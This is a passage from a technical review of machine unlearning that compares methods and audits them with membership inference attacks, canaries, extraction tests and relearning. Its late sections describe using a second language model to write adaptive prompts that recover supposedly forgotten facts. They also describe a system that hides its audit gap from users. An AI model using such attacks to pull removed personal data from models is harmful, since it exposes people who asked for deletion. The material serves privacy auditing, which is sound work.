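An example's coefficient for its own prediction, βₓ(x), corresponds to its memorization score. Georgiev and colleagues tried predicting each target from that coefficient alone, ignoring the other removed examples. This worked as well as the full datamodel for random forget sets, where the images have little to do with each other. It worked noticeably worse for sets of similar images, especially for the images with the largest errors, and multiplying all the memorization scores by a constant did not fix this.

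For example, suppose a dataset contains three nearly identical photographs, like the three copies of the letter described earlier. Models give the correct label a probability of 95% when trained on all three, 93% when trained on two, 40% when trained on one, and 2% when trained on none. On the scale of log(p / (1 − p)), the output of the original model, which was trained on all three, is 2.94. A linear datamodel fitted to random halves of the data, without the penalty that shrinks coefficients, gives each photograph a coefficient of about 2.46.

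| Photographs removed | Prediction from own coefficient only | Prediction from all removed photographs | True target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 62% | 1.2% | 2% |
| One | 62% | 62% | 93% |

When all three photographs are removed, subtracting only a photograph's own coefficient gives a target of 62%, and a model that met it would have forgotten far too little. Subtracting all three coefficients gives 2.94 − 3 × 2.46 = −4.44, or a probability of 1.2%, which is close to the true value.

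The second row shows a weakness of linear datamodels. The true effect of removing one photograph depends on how many copies remain, but its coefficient is fixed. Fine-tuning towards 62% would over-forget a photograph whose two copies remain in the training data. The experiments used forget sets of at least ten images, so they do not show how well datamodels handle a request to forget one copy among several.

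### What the predictions cost

The compute figures for datamodel matching exclude estimating the datamodels, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time computation shared by all later requests. For the main CIFAR-10 results, they trained 20,000 models on half the data each. If training on half the data takes half the compute, that equals 10,000 full retrainings. The method would therefore save compute only if it replaced more than about 10,000 retrainings, and a developer who collects requests and retrains periodically would need far fewer.

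They varied the number of models from 1,000 to 40,000. The datamodels' predictions kept improving over the whole range, but the quality of unlearning levelled off, and 1,000 models were enough for good results. Training that many still takes about as much compute as 500 full retrainings. TRAK, a faster way of estimating the coefficients, used about a thousandth of the regression's compute. It produced worse unlearning than the regression but still did better than the earlier methods.

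Even the fastest methods of this kind take at least about as much computation as training the original model once. This computation is meant to be done only once, but it may need repeating because the coefficients describe the original model and may become inaccurate after many removals. The experiments tested only single requests. Applying the method to language models would be harder because it needs a prediction for every possible output, and a language model has many thousands of possible tokens, compared with ten classes in CIFAR-10.

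### Splitting the forget set by difficulty

RUM, a method Zhao and colleagues built on their study of memorization, relies on groups of examples that should behave alike rather than on predicted targets. It divides the forget set into parts with low, medium and high memorization scores and unlearns them one after another, treating the parts it hasn't reached yet as retained data. The developer can use the same unlearning method for every part or choose a different one for each.

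The researchers removed 3,000 images, 1,000 from each level of memorization. They also split the same images into three random parts to check whether any improvement came from the grouping. The table shows tug-of-war scores on CIFAR-10. A score of 1 means a perfect match with retraining.

| Method | All at once | Three random parts | Three parts by memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
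| Sparsity | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| SalUn | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Splitting the images by memorization improved every method's results, while splitting them at random usually made results worse. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100. The best score on CIFAR-10, 0.965, came from doing nothing to the weakly memorized images, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the highly memorized ones. Doing nothing makes sense for the first group because those images already start near their targets.

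The grouping also helps SalUn, which over-forgets weakly memorized images. When SalUn removed this group first, accuracy on those images dropped too far but recovered during the later steps. The model could relearn their labels from similar retained images, much as a retrained model would learn them.

These gains are all averages. Zhao and colleagues counted the individual images on which unlearned and retrained models disagreed for the ordinary methods, but not for RUM. The 1,000 images in each group still share one stopping point, so a group can match the retrained accuracy even if some of its images are forgotten too little and others too much. The result for fine-tuning was also less clear under a membership inference attack. The gap from retraining fell from 0.120 to 0.099 with the graded split and to 0.098 with the random split.

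The order of the parts also affected the attack's results. On CIFAR-100, with gradient ascent and retain-set training, the gap was 0.059 when the weakly memorized images went first and 0.022 when they went last. The tug-of-war scores were almost the same, at 0.92 and 0.93.

The experiments also used information that a developer would lack. At each step, the researchers adjusted the settings until accuracy came close to that of a model retrained from scratch. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but RUM may perform worse without these group-level targets.

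### Cheaper ways to sort the examples

RUM needs memorization scores, which take far more compute than retraining. Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, tested several proxies that take less compute. The table gives each proxy's rank correlation with the memorization score and its extra compute as a share of one full retraining, first for CIFAR-10 and then for CIFAR-100.

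| Proxy | Correlation | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in the correct label during training | −0.80 / −0.91 | 17% / 8% |
| Share of training passes with a correct prediction | −0.71 / −0.89 | 17% / 7% |
| Change in prediction after fine-tuning on new data | 0.67 / 0.62 | 16% / 3% |
| Curvature of the loss around the example | 0.69 / 0.70 | 197% / 243% |

The first two correlations are negative because a model learns weakly memorized examples early and confidently. Measuring curvature takes about twice as much compute as retraining, so it is impractical for unlearning, which is meant to take less compute than retraining. A developer can compute the third proxy from the finished model, but the first two require records from the original training run.

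Zhao and Triantafillou then used the first three proxies to split forget sets for RUM. On CIFAR-100, sorting by average confidence raised the tug-of-war score from 0.82 to 0.89 for gradient ascent with retain-set training and from 0.80 to 0.91 for the sparsity method. Running an unlearning method in three steps took about twice as long as running it once, but much less time than retraining. Fine-tuning took 853 seconds in three steps and 379 seconds in one, while retraining took 6,255 seconds.

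The results don't fully support their conclusion that all the proxies improve both accuracy and privacy. When they replaced forget-set accuracy in the tug-of-war score with the result of a membership inference attack, sorting by confidence lowered fine-tuning's score from 0.88 to 0.86. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it shows only that there was no clear gain. The proxies are also hard to compare because each selected a different set of images to remove.

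These scores are also averages. If RUM leaves the low-memorization group alone, a strongly memorized photograph that the proxy wrongly places in that group would keep its full influence on the model.

### Treating texts one by one, and weighing forgetting by hardness

*To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (Barbulescu and Triantafillou, 2024) presents a related approach for language models that works on individual texts. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the approach unlearns only the most strongly memorized texts in the forget set. It leaves weakly memorized texts alone for the same reason that RUM's best version does, and so avoids raising their loss needlessly.

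Selecting texts one at a time does not determine how much the model should forget each one. If a developer selects a famous quotation because the model can reproduce it, a model retrained without it might reproduce it too, and removing it completely would then be over-forgetting. Zhao and Triantafillou credit the approach with state-of-the-art performance on memorized text, but overall performance does not show whether each text ended near its own retrained value.

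*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) focuses on the conflict between forgetting and keeping the model useful. Many methods add a loss for the forget set to a loss for the retain set, with a weight to balance them. The paper argues that this guarantees neither goal and does not adjust the updates to how hard the forget set is to remove. Its own algorithm uses a measure of hardness to reduce how much usefulness the model loses when it forgets. The paper also criticises earlier difficulty measures, including those of Zhao and colleagues, for having no formal connection to unlearning performance. The privacy loss that Sepahvand and colleagues use does have such a connection, but only for noisy fine-tuning.

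Balancing the two losses better could reduce the damage that unlearning does to the rest of the model. But both losses are computed over whole sets, so lowering them improves the average result without showing that any particular item was removed correctly. Knowing that an item is hard to remove can justify a larger update, but the developer still doesn't know how large it should be.

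## What does removal do to the examples that stay?

Removing some people's data can harm the people whose data stays. It may become easier to tell that their records are in the training data, or the model may perform worse on those records.

### The privacy onion effect

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tested what happens when a developer removes the most exposed examples and retrains from scratch. They used LiRA, the per-example attack that Hayes and colleagues later adapted into U-LiRA. They ran it on 200,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and measured how often it correctly guessed whether each of the 50,000 images had been used in training. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on random halves of the other 45,000 and ran the attack again.

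The attack had originally detected 1.5% of training images at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It had detected only 0.1% of the 45,000 images that would stay, so removing the other 5,000 should have lowered the overall rate to 0.1%. After retraining, the rate was 0.6%, which was lower than the original average but about six times the earlier rate for the images that stayed.

The name comes from how removing one layer of exposed examples uncovers another. The new models were never trained on the removed images, so even perfect unlearning would expose the remaining images just as much.

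Part of the sixfold increase may come from the attack's cutoff. The researchers calculated the 0.1% figure with a cutoff chosen on all 50,000 images. If the most exposed images also caused many of the false alarms, a cutoff chosen on the other 45,000 could be lower and detect more of those images, even if the models' outputs for them were exactly the same as before. Results for individual images avoid this problem.

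### Unusual images hide one another

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the effect. It was not due to chance, because scores from two separate batches of 100,000 models had a correlation of 0.9998. The smaller training set did not cause it either, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack's success almost unchanged. The effect also persisted after they deleted 5,275 duplicates. To test whether removing memorized images frees capacity to memorize others, they filled the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100. This did not protect the remaining images, so they ruled out freed capacity too.

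The researchers' explanation is that an unusual image stands out less when the training data contains similar, even more unusual ones. They tested this on ten images without duplicates whose exposure had risen sharply. Removing all 5,000 exposed images had raised the attack's average accuracy on these ten from 71% to 90%. Removing only 25 images, chosen separately for each target, raised it to 82%, more than half of that increase. The same procedure had less effect on ten random images (67% to 71%) and on ten that the attack could hardly identify at first (51% to 57%).

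A privacy assessment can therefore go out of date when other people delete their data. If three patients in a training set have the same rare disease and two withdraw, the third may become easier to identify. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker could ask to have records removed because they hide a target. The attacker would need the right to delete those records, for example from having contributed them.

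### Exposure after approximate unlearning

Hayes and colleagues found that approximate methods can also make retained images easier to identify as training data. On CIFAR-10, they ran U-LiRA on retained images before and after unlearning 200 other images from the same class. After NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, the membership probability rose for nearly 70% of the retained images. It rose for more than half of them after SCRUB and after sparsity.

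If unlearning only shifted these probabilities at random, about half would rise, so the result for NegGrad+ is fairly strong evidence of harm, while "more than half" is weak evidence. The shares also don't show how much the probabilities rose.

The onion effect probably explains little of this. The forget sets were random and contained about 8% of the class's training images, and Carlini and colleagues found almost no effect from removing 10% of the data at random. Hayes and colleagues suggest overfitting instead. Many unlearning methods fine-tune on the retain set, which can widen the gap between the model's confidence on images it trained on and its confidence on new ones. They did not test this explanation. Testing it would require varying the amount of fine-tuning while keeping the rest of the method fixed.

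### Retained images that the model forgets

Naderloui and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem. They measured accuracy on the vulnerable (highly memorized) images in the retain set, which the table compares with accuracy on the whole retain set.

| Model | CIFAR-10: all retained | CIFAR-10: vulnerable | CIFAR-100: all retained | CIFAR-100: vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.8% | 96.2% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
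| Sparsity | 94.8% | 45.1% | 87.5% | 50.5% |
| SCRUB | 97.6% | 70.1% | 96.0% | 83.7% |
| GA+ | 94.4% | 62.5% | 99.1% | 100% |
| NegGrad+ | 96.9% | 81.0% | 91.9% | 87.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the unlearned models labelled an average of 65% of the vulnerable images correctly, compared with 96% for the retrained model. Their accuracy on the whole retain set was only 2 to 5 points lower than the retrained model's. This kind of loss can be hard to see in overall accuracy, because if vulnerable images make up 2.5% of the retain set, a 31-point drop on them lowers the overall figure by less than one point.

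GA+ kept every vulnerable image on CIFAR-100, so the loss is not inevitable. Sparsity lost the most on both datasets. Naderloui and colleagues suspect this is because it set about 60% of the weights to zero, leaving less room for unusual images.

Feldman's long-tail argument is that memorizing an image can help a model label similar new ones. The damage may therefore extend beyond the training data. Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images was 90.7% after retraining and between 84.2% and 89.6% after unlearning. These figures don't show whether the extra errors were on images that resemble the lost ones.

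### How exposure and forgetting can occur together

The two findings may concern different images. Hayes and colleagues tested all retained images of one class, most of which were probably typical. Fine-tuning can quickly make a model more confident about typical images. An unusual image has few similar images to support its label, so gradient ascent or pruning can erase what the model memorized about it, and brief fine-tuning may not restore that memorized information.

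Both can also happen to the same image, because accuracy depends only on which label ranks first, while a membership attack compares the model's confidence with that of models that never trained on the image. Take an invented example in which models give the correct label these probabilities:

| | Trained on the image | Never trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning others | 95% | 50% |
| After unlearning others | 30% | 1% |

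If another label has a probability of 60% after unlearning, the model gets the retained image wrong. But on the log(p / (1 − p)) scale, the gap between the columns has grown from 2.9 to 3.7. If the standard deviation is 1.5 in each case, a per-example attack would be right 89% of the time, up from 84%.

Neither result measures accuracy and exposure on the same images. RULI could, because its shadow models also allow a comparison between retained images and images never in the training data.

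### Comparing the models before and after removal

Someone who requests a deletion may query the model before and after to check that it worked. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, show that the same person can use the two sets of answers to investigate other people's data. For each image, their attack calculates

Δ = (probability of the correct label after removal) − (probability before removal).

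The probability for a retained image usually changes little after unlearning, because both the original and unlearned models have memorized the image. The probability for a never-seen image tends to shift more. Suppose a retained photograph has a probability of 90% in both models, while a never-seen one falls from 98% to 90%. The original model gives the never-seen photograph a higher probability, and the unlearned model gives both the same probability, so only the change between models correctly suggests which photograph was retained.

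The attack rescales Δ as log((1 + Δ) / (1 − Δ)) and compares likelihoods as U-LiRA does. But it is a population attack, so it fits one Gaussian to all retained images and another to all never-seen images.

Xue and colleagues removed 5% of the training data and retrained. With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the attack was right 94% of the time using both the original and retrained models, compared with 84% using only the original and 86% using only the retrained one. On SVHN, it was right 82% of the time with both and 70% with either alone.

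The CIFAR-10 result may overstate the risk. Retraining lowered the network's accuracy on new images from 81% to 67%, far more than losing 5% of the data would normally cause. Such a drop makes images that were never in the training data easier to recognise by the change in the network's confidence on them. On SVHN, accuracy fell by less than one point, but access to both models still improved the attack by 12 points.

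The attack was generally less effective after approximate unlearning. Xue and colleagues attribute this to approximate methods affecting retained data more, which makes the model's confidence on that data less stable. Damage to the model's predictions on retained images can therefore partly hide those images from this attack.

### Telling retained, removed and never-seen data apart

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, also use the probability a model gives the correct label before and after removal, but they train a small classifier to sort images into retained, removed and never-seen. On CIFAR-10, an older attack that uses only one model identified 80% of retained images as training data before removal and 93% after retraining. The new attack, which uses the models from before and after removal, identified 96%. The older attack also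 identified more retained images after each of the four other unlearning methods, including sharding.

These percentages leave out how many never-seen images the attacks wrongly flagged, and an attack that flagged more images of every kind would also score higher. At a fixed false positive rate of 5%, the new attack detected 44% of retained images on CIFAR-100 after retraining, and 13% on CINIC-10, another set of small photographs. It detected nearly all retained images on Tiny-ImageNet, but the retrained model there was severely overfitted, labelling only 13% of new images correctly. When neither CIFAR-10 model was much overfitted, the three-way attack scored 38%, compared with 33% for guessing.

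Fu and colleagues interpret the rise after retraining as an onion effect across the whole retain set. That is doubtful, because they removed a random 2% of the data, and Carlini and colleagues saw almost no change after a larger random removal. In another test by Fu and colleagues, on CIFAR-10, the attack's score for retained images, which combines missed images and false alarms, was 59% when they removed the most vulnerable images and 81% when they removed the least vulnerable. This is the opposite of what we would expect from an onion effect. However, the score also depends on how often the attack confuses retained images with removed ones, so the test does not isolate the onion effect.

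### Does a privacy guarantee survive unlearning?

Some developers limit exposure in advance by training with differential privacy. The added noise limits the privacy loss, ε, for every training example. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attack's true positive rate on any example is at most about 7.4 times its false positive rate. Later changes to the weights cannot weaken this guarantee if they don't use the training data. Many unlearning methods reuse the retained data without added noise, so the guarantee no longer covers the result.

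*Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (Gu, He and Chen, 2025) checks whether retained images stay within the limit. Its attack, A-LiRA, needs fewer shadow models to estimate how a model's confidence varies. It trains one model with the target image and one without it, then queries both with 100 flipped, rotated or shifted versions of the image. It uses the variation between these versions in place of the variation between hundreds of models, which assumes that the two are similar. On CIFAR-10, A-LiRA took 0.53 GPU-hours per image, compared with 4.76 for LiRA, and detected slightly more training images at a 1% false positive rate (10.3% against 9.7%).

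Gu and colleagues tested three unlearning methods, including SalUn, and with ε = 2 all three pushed some retained images over the limit. Removing the riskiest images pushed more of them over than removing the safest did, as expected from the onion effect.

Chance may explain some of these failures. The audit tests each image using about 250 models that trained on it and 250 that did not, and takes the highest ratio of true to false positives across cutoffs. Even if the attack did no better than chance, about 2% of images would exceed the limit at the cutoff that allows one false positive. But chance should affect both kinds of removal equally, so the difference between them is better evidence than the failures alone.

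### What each attacker can see

The studies make very different assumptions about access.

| Study | Model before removal | Model after removal | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Not needed | Outputs | Similar data and the training method |
| Hayes and colleagues | Not needed | Outputs | Similar data and the training and unlearning methods |
| Xue and colleagues | Outputs | Outputs | Similar data, the network design and both methods |
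| Fu and colleagues | Outputs | Outputs | A dataset for training shadow models |
| Gu and colleagues | Full access | Full access | All the training data and the list of removed items |

Hayes and colleagues ran their attack on both models to measure the change in exposure, but each run used only one model. Gu and colleagues assume access that an internal auditor is more likely to have than an outsider. Fu and colleagues assume the least knowledge of the system, but their attacker still needs the target's outputs from both versions.

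A developer can make it harder to compare the old and new models by withdrawing the old one, but anyone who saved its outputs or downloaded its weights can still compare them. Withdrawing the old model also doesn't prevent the onion effect, which an attacker can exploit using only the new model.

Hayes and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on the retain set with differential privacy. When Fu and colleagues instead applied differential privacy with ε = 5 throughout the training of a small network on CIFAR-10, their attack's score for retained images fell from 67% to 12%, but accuracy on new images also fell, from 68% to 50%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered the attack's score to 42% and accuracy to 63%. Returning only the predicted label left accuracy unchanged, but the attack still scored 61%.

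## How can single items be checked in a large language model?

The per-example tests described so far compare an unlearned model with many models that never trained on the item. This is not feasible for a frontier language model. One GPT-4 training run cost an estimated $100 million, so 20 retrained models would cost about $2 billion. Training each model on a random half of the data, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, would let researchers test many items with the same models. But it would still take dozens of runs, and the results would apply to models trained on only half the data.

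Testers therefore rely on substitutes. They can repeat only the last stage of training, check whether the model reproduces a particular text, plant test items before training, or try to bring the removed information back. None of these gives the target value for an ordinary document in the main training data.

### Shadow models for fine-tuning data

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They pre-train it on a huge collection of text, which takes most of the computation, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set. A tester can repeat the fine-tuning many times from the same pre-trained model and run U-LiRA on the resulting models, but this works only for items in the fine-tuning data.

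Hayes and colleagues took this approach in the PaLM 2 experiment mentioned earlier. They combined LIMA, a collection of 1,000 prompts with high-quality answers, with 300 planted items of three kinds:

- 100 random strings of letters and digits
- 100 requests for private information with invented answers, such as a person's salary
- 100 harmless questions with false answers, such as that the moon is made of cheese and cardboard

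The researchers fine-tuned 20 models on all 1,300 items and 20 on LIMA alone, changing only the order of the data between runs. The models trained on the planted items could complete every planted item from its prompt. The researchers then unlearned one kind of item at a time, using either gradient ascent or fine-tuning on the remaining data. This procedure, as described, produces 120 unlearned models (20 models × 3 kinds of item × 2 methods). The paper reports 2,400 because it also multiplies by the 20 models trained without the planted items.

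For each item, U-LiRA estimated typical losses from ten unlearned models and ten that had never been trained on the item, then classified the other ten of each. When the unlearning method was fine-tuning on the remaining data, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher throughout unlearning for the personal facts and the false answers. A population attack was much less accurate. The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes and easy to detect again by the tenth. A tester who had planted only random strings and stopped after two passes would therefore have approved fine-tuning, even though it left the personal facts easy to detect. Gradient ascent did not hide any of the three kinds of item either.

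The high accuracy shows that the unlearned models differ from models without the planted data, but not how much of the difference comes from any one item. The comparison models were trained on none of the 300 planted items, while each unlearned model was trained on all of them and then unlearned only 100. A model that has learned 99 invented salaries may have a lower loss on another one just because it has learned the format. A better comparison for removing the personal facts would be a model fine-tuned on LIMA and the other 200 planted items.

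Naderloui and colleagues ran a similar test on two much smaller models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m. They fine-tuned both on 15,000 records from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and used RULI to test sequences of seven tokens. Their 60 shadow models gave them about 20 observations of each sequence in each condition. They tested two unlearning methods. One combined gradient ascent with retain-set training, and the other was NPO, which lowers the model's confidence in the removed text relative to the original model. Both methods ended with more fine-tuning on the remaining records.

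RULI detected more removed sequences than a population attack did for every combination of model and method. Pythia-70m generally leaked more than GPT-2 small, especially after gradient ascent. The highest detection rate was the 54% reported earlier, at a false positive rate of 1%, which allows only two or three false alarms among 250 never-seen sequences. The efficacy test, which compares unlearned outputs with retrained ones, was correct in up to 90% of cases. Removed and never-seen sequences came from the same source and rarely matched exactly, so differences in content probably explain little of these results.

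Naderloui and colleagues warn that per-example attacks may be impractical for production-scale models. Results from a small model may not carry over either, because models differ in which texts they memorize. (A later section covers how reliable membership inference is on language models.)

### Exposure: ranking a secret against its alternatives

Extraction tests need only the finished model. One of the oldest for single items measures exposure, which Nicholas Carlini and others introduced in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). The tester adds a sentence such as "the access code is 482913" to the training data, choosing the code at random. After training, the tester ranks all possible codes by the probability the model gives them in that sentence. Then

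exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the inserted code).

With a million possible codes, the code in first place has an exposure of log₂(1,000,000) = 19.9, and one in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1. If unlearning moves the inserted code from first place to 1,000th, its exposure falls by half, to about 10. But a model that had never seen the code would rank it in the top thousand only 0.1% of the time, so the code has almost certainly left a trace.

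Exposure needs no retrained models because the tester knows the target in advance. A randomly chosen code is equally likely to have any rank in a model that never saw it. (The version that Baluta and colleagues used for translation does need a reference model.)

However, exposure is poor at detecting over-forgetting. A code ranked among the last thousand is as suspicious as one ranked among the first thousand, but its exposure is close to 0, compared with 1 for a code in the middle. Testers can catch both errors by looking at the rank itself.

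Real secrets are harder to test because they are not chosen at random. A model trained on Enron emails might rank a telephone number with Houston's area code highly even if that number was not in the emails.

Exposure can also disagree with tests based on a model's answers. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) measured both in unlearned vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In some cases, exposure rose while scores for the generated answers fell. The paper interprets this as a sign that unlearning had masked the information without removing it.

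### How many attempts does it take to extract a passage?

For a real passage, a tester can calculate how likely the model is to produce it within a given number of attempts. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* calls a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent samples have a probability of at least p of containing it at least once. If a single sample reproduces the passage with probability q, then

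probability of at least one copy in n samples = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

and the number of samples needed is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

In the paper's example, Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, receives the first 50 tokens of a training passage. It picks each following token at random from the 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, and produces the correct next 50 tokens 16.2% of the time. A user would need about six attempts on average to get a copy, and 14 attempts give a better than 90% chance of at least one.

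A test that always takes the most likely token fails to reproduce this passage. The first 36 tokens match, but the correct 37th token is only the second most likely, and the text diverges from there. An unlearning method could therefore pass such a test by moving one token from first to second place, although users could still extract the passage within a few attempts. If unlearning instead lowered q from 16.2% to 0.1%, a 90% chance of extraction would take about 2,300 attempts.

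The tester doesn't have to generate all these samples, because the token probabilities give q in one query. In the paper's test, which used 1,000 generated samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, the results matched the formula.

The paper sets no general limit for n and p, because the acceptable risk depends on the information. A developer might tolerate easy extraction of a common phrase but not of a credit card number, because a thief can check each number the model produces elsewhere.

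This test's main weakness for unlearning is that it has no target value. An extraction probability near zero may be right for a private letter but wrong for a famous quotation. The test also misses most over-forgetting. If a model that never saw a passage gives each of its 50 tokens a probability of 20%, it gives the whole passage a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. A model that has over-forgotten the passage might give it 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but nobody could extract the passage from either model.

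Cooper and colleagues add that this kind of test works better on models that only continue a text than on chatbots. If a chatbot fails to continue a document, the reason may therefore be its training in conversation rather than the removal of the document.

### Comparing probabilities before and after

A developer who still has the original model can measure how much unlearning changed a particular item. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, the audit of eleven methods mentioned earlier, define the gap for a response of T tokens as

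G = (1/T) · Σₜ [log p(token t; original model) − log p(token t; unlearned model)].

For an individual request, the developer compares the gap G with a threshold. A large gap shows that the model now gives the text a lower probability, but how large the gap should be depends on the item's target value.

The added training step, used for methods with a weak audit signal, pushes every removed item towards the same minimum gap of 6. This gap makes each token, on average, about e⁶ ≈ 400 times less likely than before. A token with a probability of 90% would fall to about 0.2%, which is far too low if a retrained model would give it 85%. The step therefore makes deletions easier to demonstrate but risks over-forgetting.

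The system hides the gap from users by having the original model draft each answer and rejecting any draft whose gap is too large. The original weights, which still reflect the deleted data, therefore remain in use.

### Canaries planted before training

Before training, a developer can plant many canaries in the data and hold out others as controls. For example, the developer could generate 1,000 random codes and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it. The roughly 500 codes left out are of the same kind as those included, so their losses in the trained model show what losses the included codes should have after unlearning, without any retraining. One decision rule can serve all the codes because they are so alike, whereas ordinary documents vary too much for a single rule.

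The developer needs to measure the loss on the left-out codes both before and after unlearning. Unlearning one group of random strings can raise the loss on all random strings, as Hayes and colleagues suspected in their experiment with per-string targets. The removed codes would then match the left-out ones after unlearning, even though the loss on both was far from its level in a retrained model.

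Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) used this kind of random selection to audit differential privacy with a single training run. The auditor ranks the canaries by loss and guesses that those with the lowest losses were in the training data and those with the highest were not. The auditor can skip the canaries in between. If training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε and a δ of zero, each guess is right with a probability of at most

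e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

With ε = 0, an auditor can expect to guess correctly at most 50% of the time. If the auditor gets 80 of 100 guesses right, then with 95% confidence the true success rate is at least about 72%, so ε is at least log(0.72/0.28), or about 0.95. A developer who had claimed an ε of 0.5 would have to withdraw the claim.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues, who extended this approach, say that unlearning audits need more runs. This is because the formal definition of unlearning has to hold for every possible forget set, not just for one example at a time, which leaves a weaker signal for each canary. To audit methods without guarantees, they used 50 runs to learn how removed and never-seen batches differ and ten more to test the resulting guesses.

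One of their tests used a small model that predicts text one character at a time. They trained it on the lines of 300 roles from Shakespeare and took the forget sets from 33 of them. The lower limit on ε was 16.1 for fine-tuning on the retain set, 4.2 for a method based on second derivatives, and 0.17 for gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning. Accuracy was almost the same for nearly every setting, so it would not have revealed these differences.

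On CIFAR-100, the limit for gradient ascent was 79.5 when the forget set was random, so the method's low figure is not evidence that it is safe. Both limits are for whole forget sets, not single roles or images.

### Why canaries differ from real items

The choice of canary can determine the result. According to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), canaries unlike the rest of the data give the strongest signal and approximate the worst case, while those that resemble the private data are better at reassuring people that records like theirs are not vulnerable. The paper generates canaries with a language model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

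Developers also won't want to test a commercial model in a way that lowers its quality. *UniAud* (2025) builds canaries for GPT-2 from new tokens added to the vocabulary. Training on them does not change the model's representations of ordinary tokens, and the loss of quality is trivial when the training set is large. But a string of artificial tokens has little in common with a person's email, so removing the string is weak evidence that the email would be removed too.

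Even realistic canaries can give wrong results, as did the Enron canaries that Wei and colleagues made by changing only the area codes. The table shows PrivLeak for Llama-2 7B on the phone-number data, measured with an attack based on each text's least likely tokens. Positive values mean under-forgetting.

| | Random emails | Canaries | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.076 | 0.115 | 0.179 |
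| After SCRUB | 0.074 | −0.031 | 0.177 |

SCRUB removed all the leakage measured with the canaries and slightly over-forgot, but the real emails with rare codes leaked almost as much as before. The exact figures are uncertain because there was only one random seed, but a developer who tested only the canaries would have missed this remaining leakage.

### Asking the question in another way

A model can stop reproducing a text and still reveal the information in it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes one question where unlearning lowered the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and the output's overlap with its wording from 1.00 to 0.20. The new answer still contained the private detail, the word "English", even though the item would have seemed almost completely removed by either measure.

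Testers therefore ask about the same fact in several ways and check the content of each answer. They also need to know whether the model could answer before unlearning, since a wrong answer is not evidence of removal if the model never got the question right. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) separates the questions that the original model could answer from those it could not, and reports the loss on each question before and after unlearning. Its questions cover four topics, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. It treats a higher loss on the removed questions as success, so it does not show whether the loss on any of them rose past its target.

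In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of a question matters. They applied four unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, and asked 40 TOFU questions about two invented authors. Several methods had a forget quality above 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. A second language model then wrote prompts to recover the answers and revised those that failed. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses leaked information, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning. When the researchers simply asked the questions in seven other languages, only 2.95% of the responses leaked information.

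A developer who tested only plain translations would therefore have found almost nothing. The high rates are less certain than they look, because a language model judged the responses and any leakage score above 0.2 counted, so partial answers could qualify. People who checked ten responses by hand agreed with the automated verdict on seven. A model never trained on the two authors might also get some answers right by guessing or from hints in the prompts, so it would be a better comparison than the model without unlearning.

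The percentages are shares of the 320 responses for each method (eight kinds of prompt for each question), rather than of the 40 questions. For a deletion request, one successful prompt is enough to show that the information is still accessible. The share of questions with at least one leak is at least as high as the average leak rate and may be much higher.

Tests should also cover facts that the deletion request left out. *Confess What You Know*, a 2026 study of forget sets that don't match what a model knows, found that unlearning some memorized facts about an entity did not make the model forget other leaked facts about the same entity. If a person asks for their address and telephone number to be removed, the model may still give out their date of birth.

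### Brief retraining

Recovery tests can also change the model. The tester briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the removed data or on related text, then checks whether the rest comes back. A milder version puts background information in the prompt without changing the weights. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), studies consistently find that such relearning can quickly restore much of the removed knowledge.

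To test one item, the tester has to keep it out of the retraining data, since any model can learn an item by training on it. Suppose a developer has tried to remove 20 facts about an invented author. The tester retrains the model on 19 of them and asks about the twentieth. If the model answers correctly, and the answer is hard to guess from the other 19, the fact was probably still in the weights. Testing every fact this way would take 20 short training runs, each leaving out a different fact.

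Retraining on the removed item can still be informative, but only if the tester compares how fast the item returns with how fast a model that never saw it learns it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison by fine-tuning unlearned Llama 2 models on the TOFU forget set and tracking how much their answers overlap with the original answers. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered quickly. Those unlearned with the paper's own method resisted longer but did not match a model retrained without the forget set. The curves are averages over the forget set, so they do not show which answers returned first.

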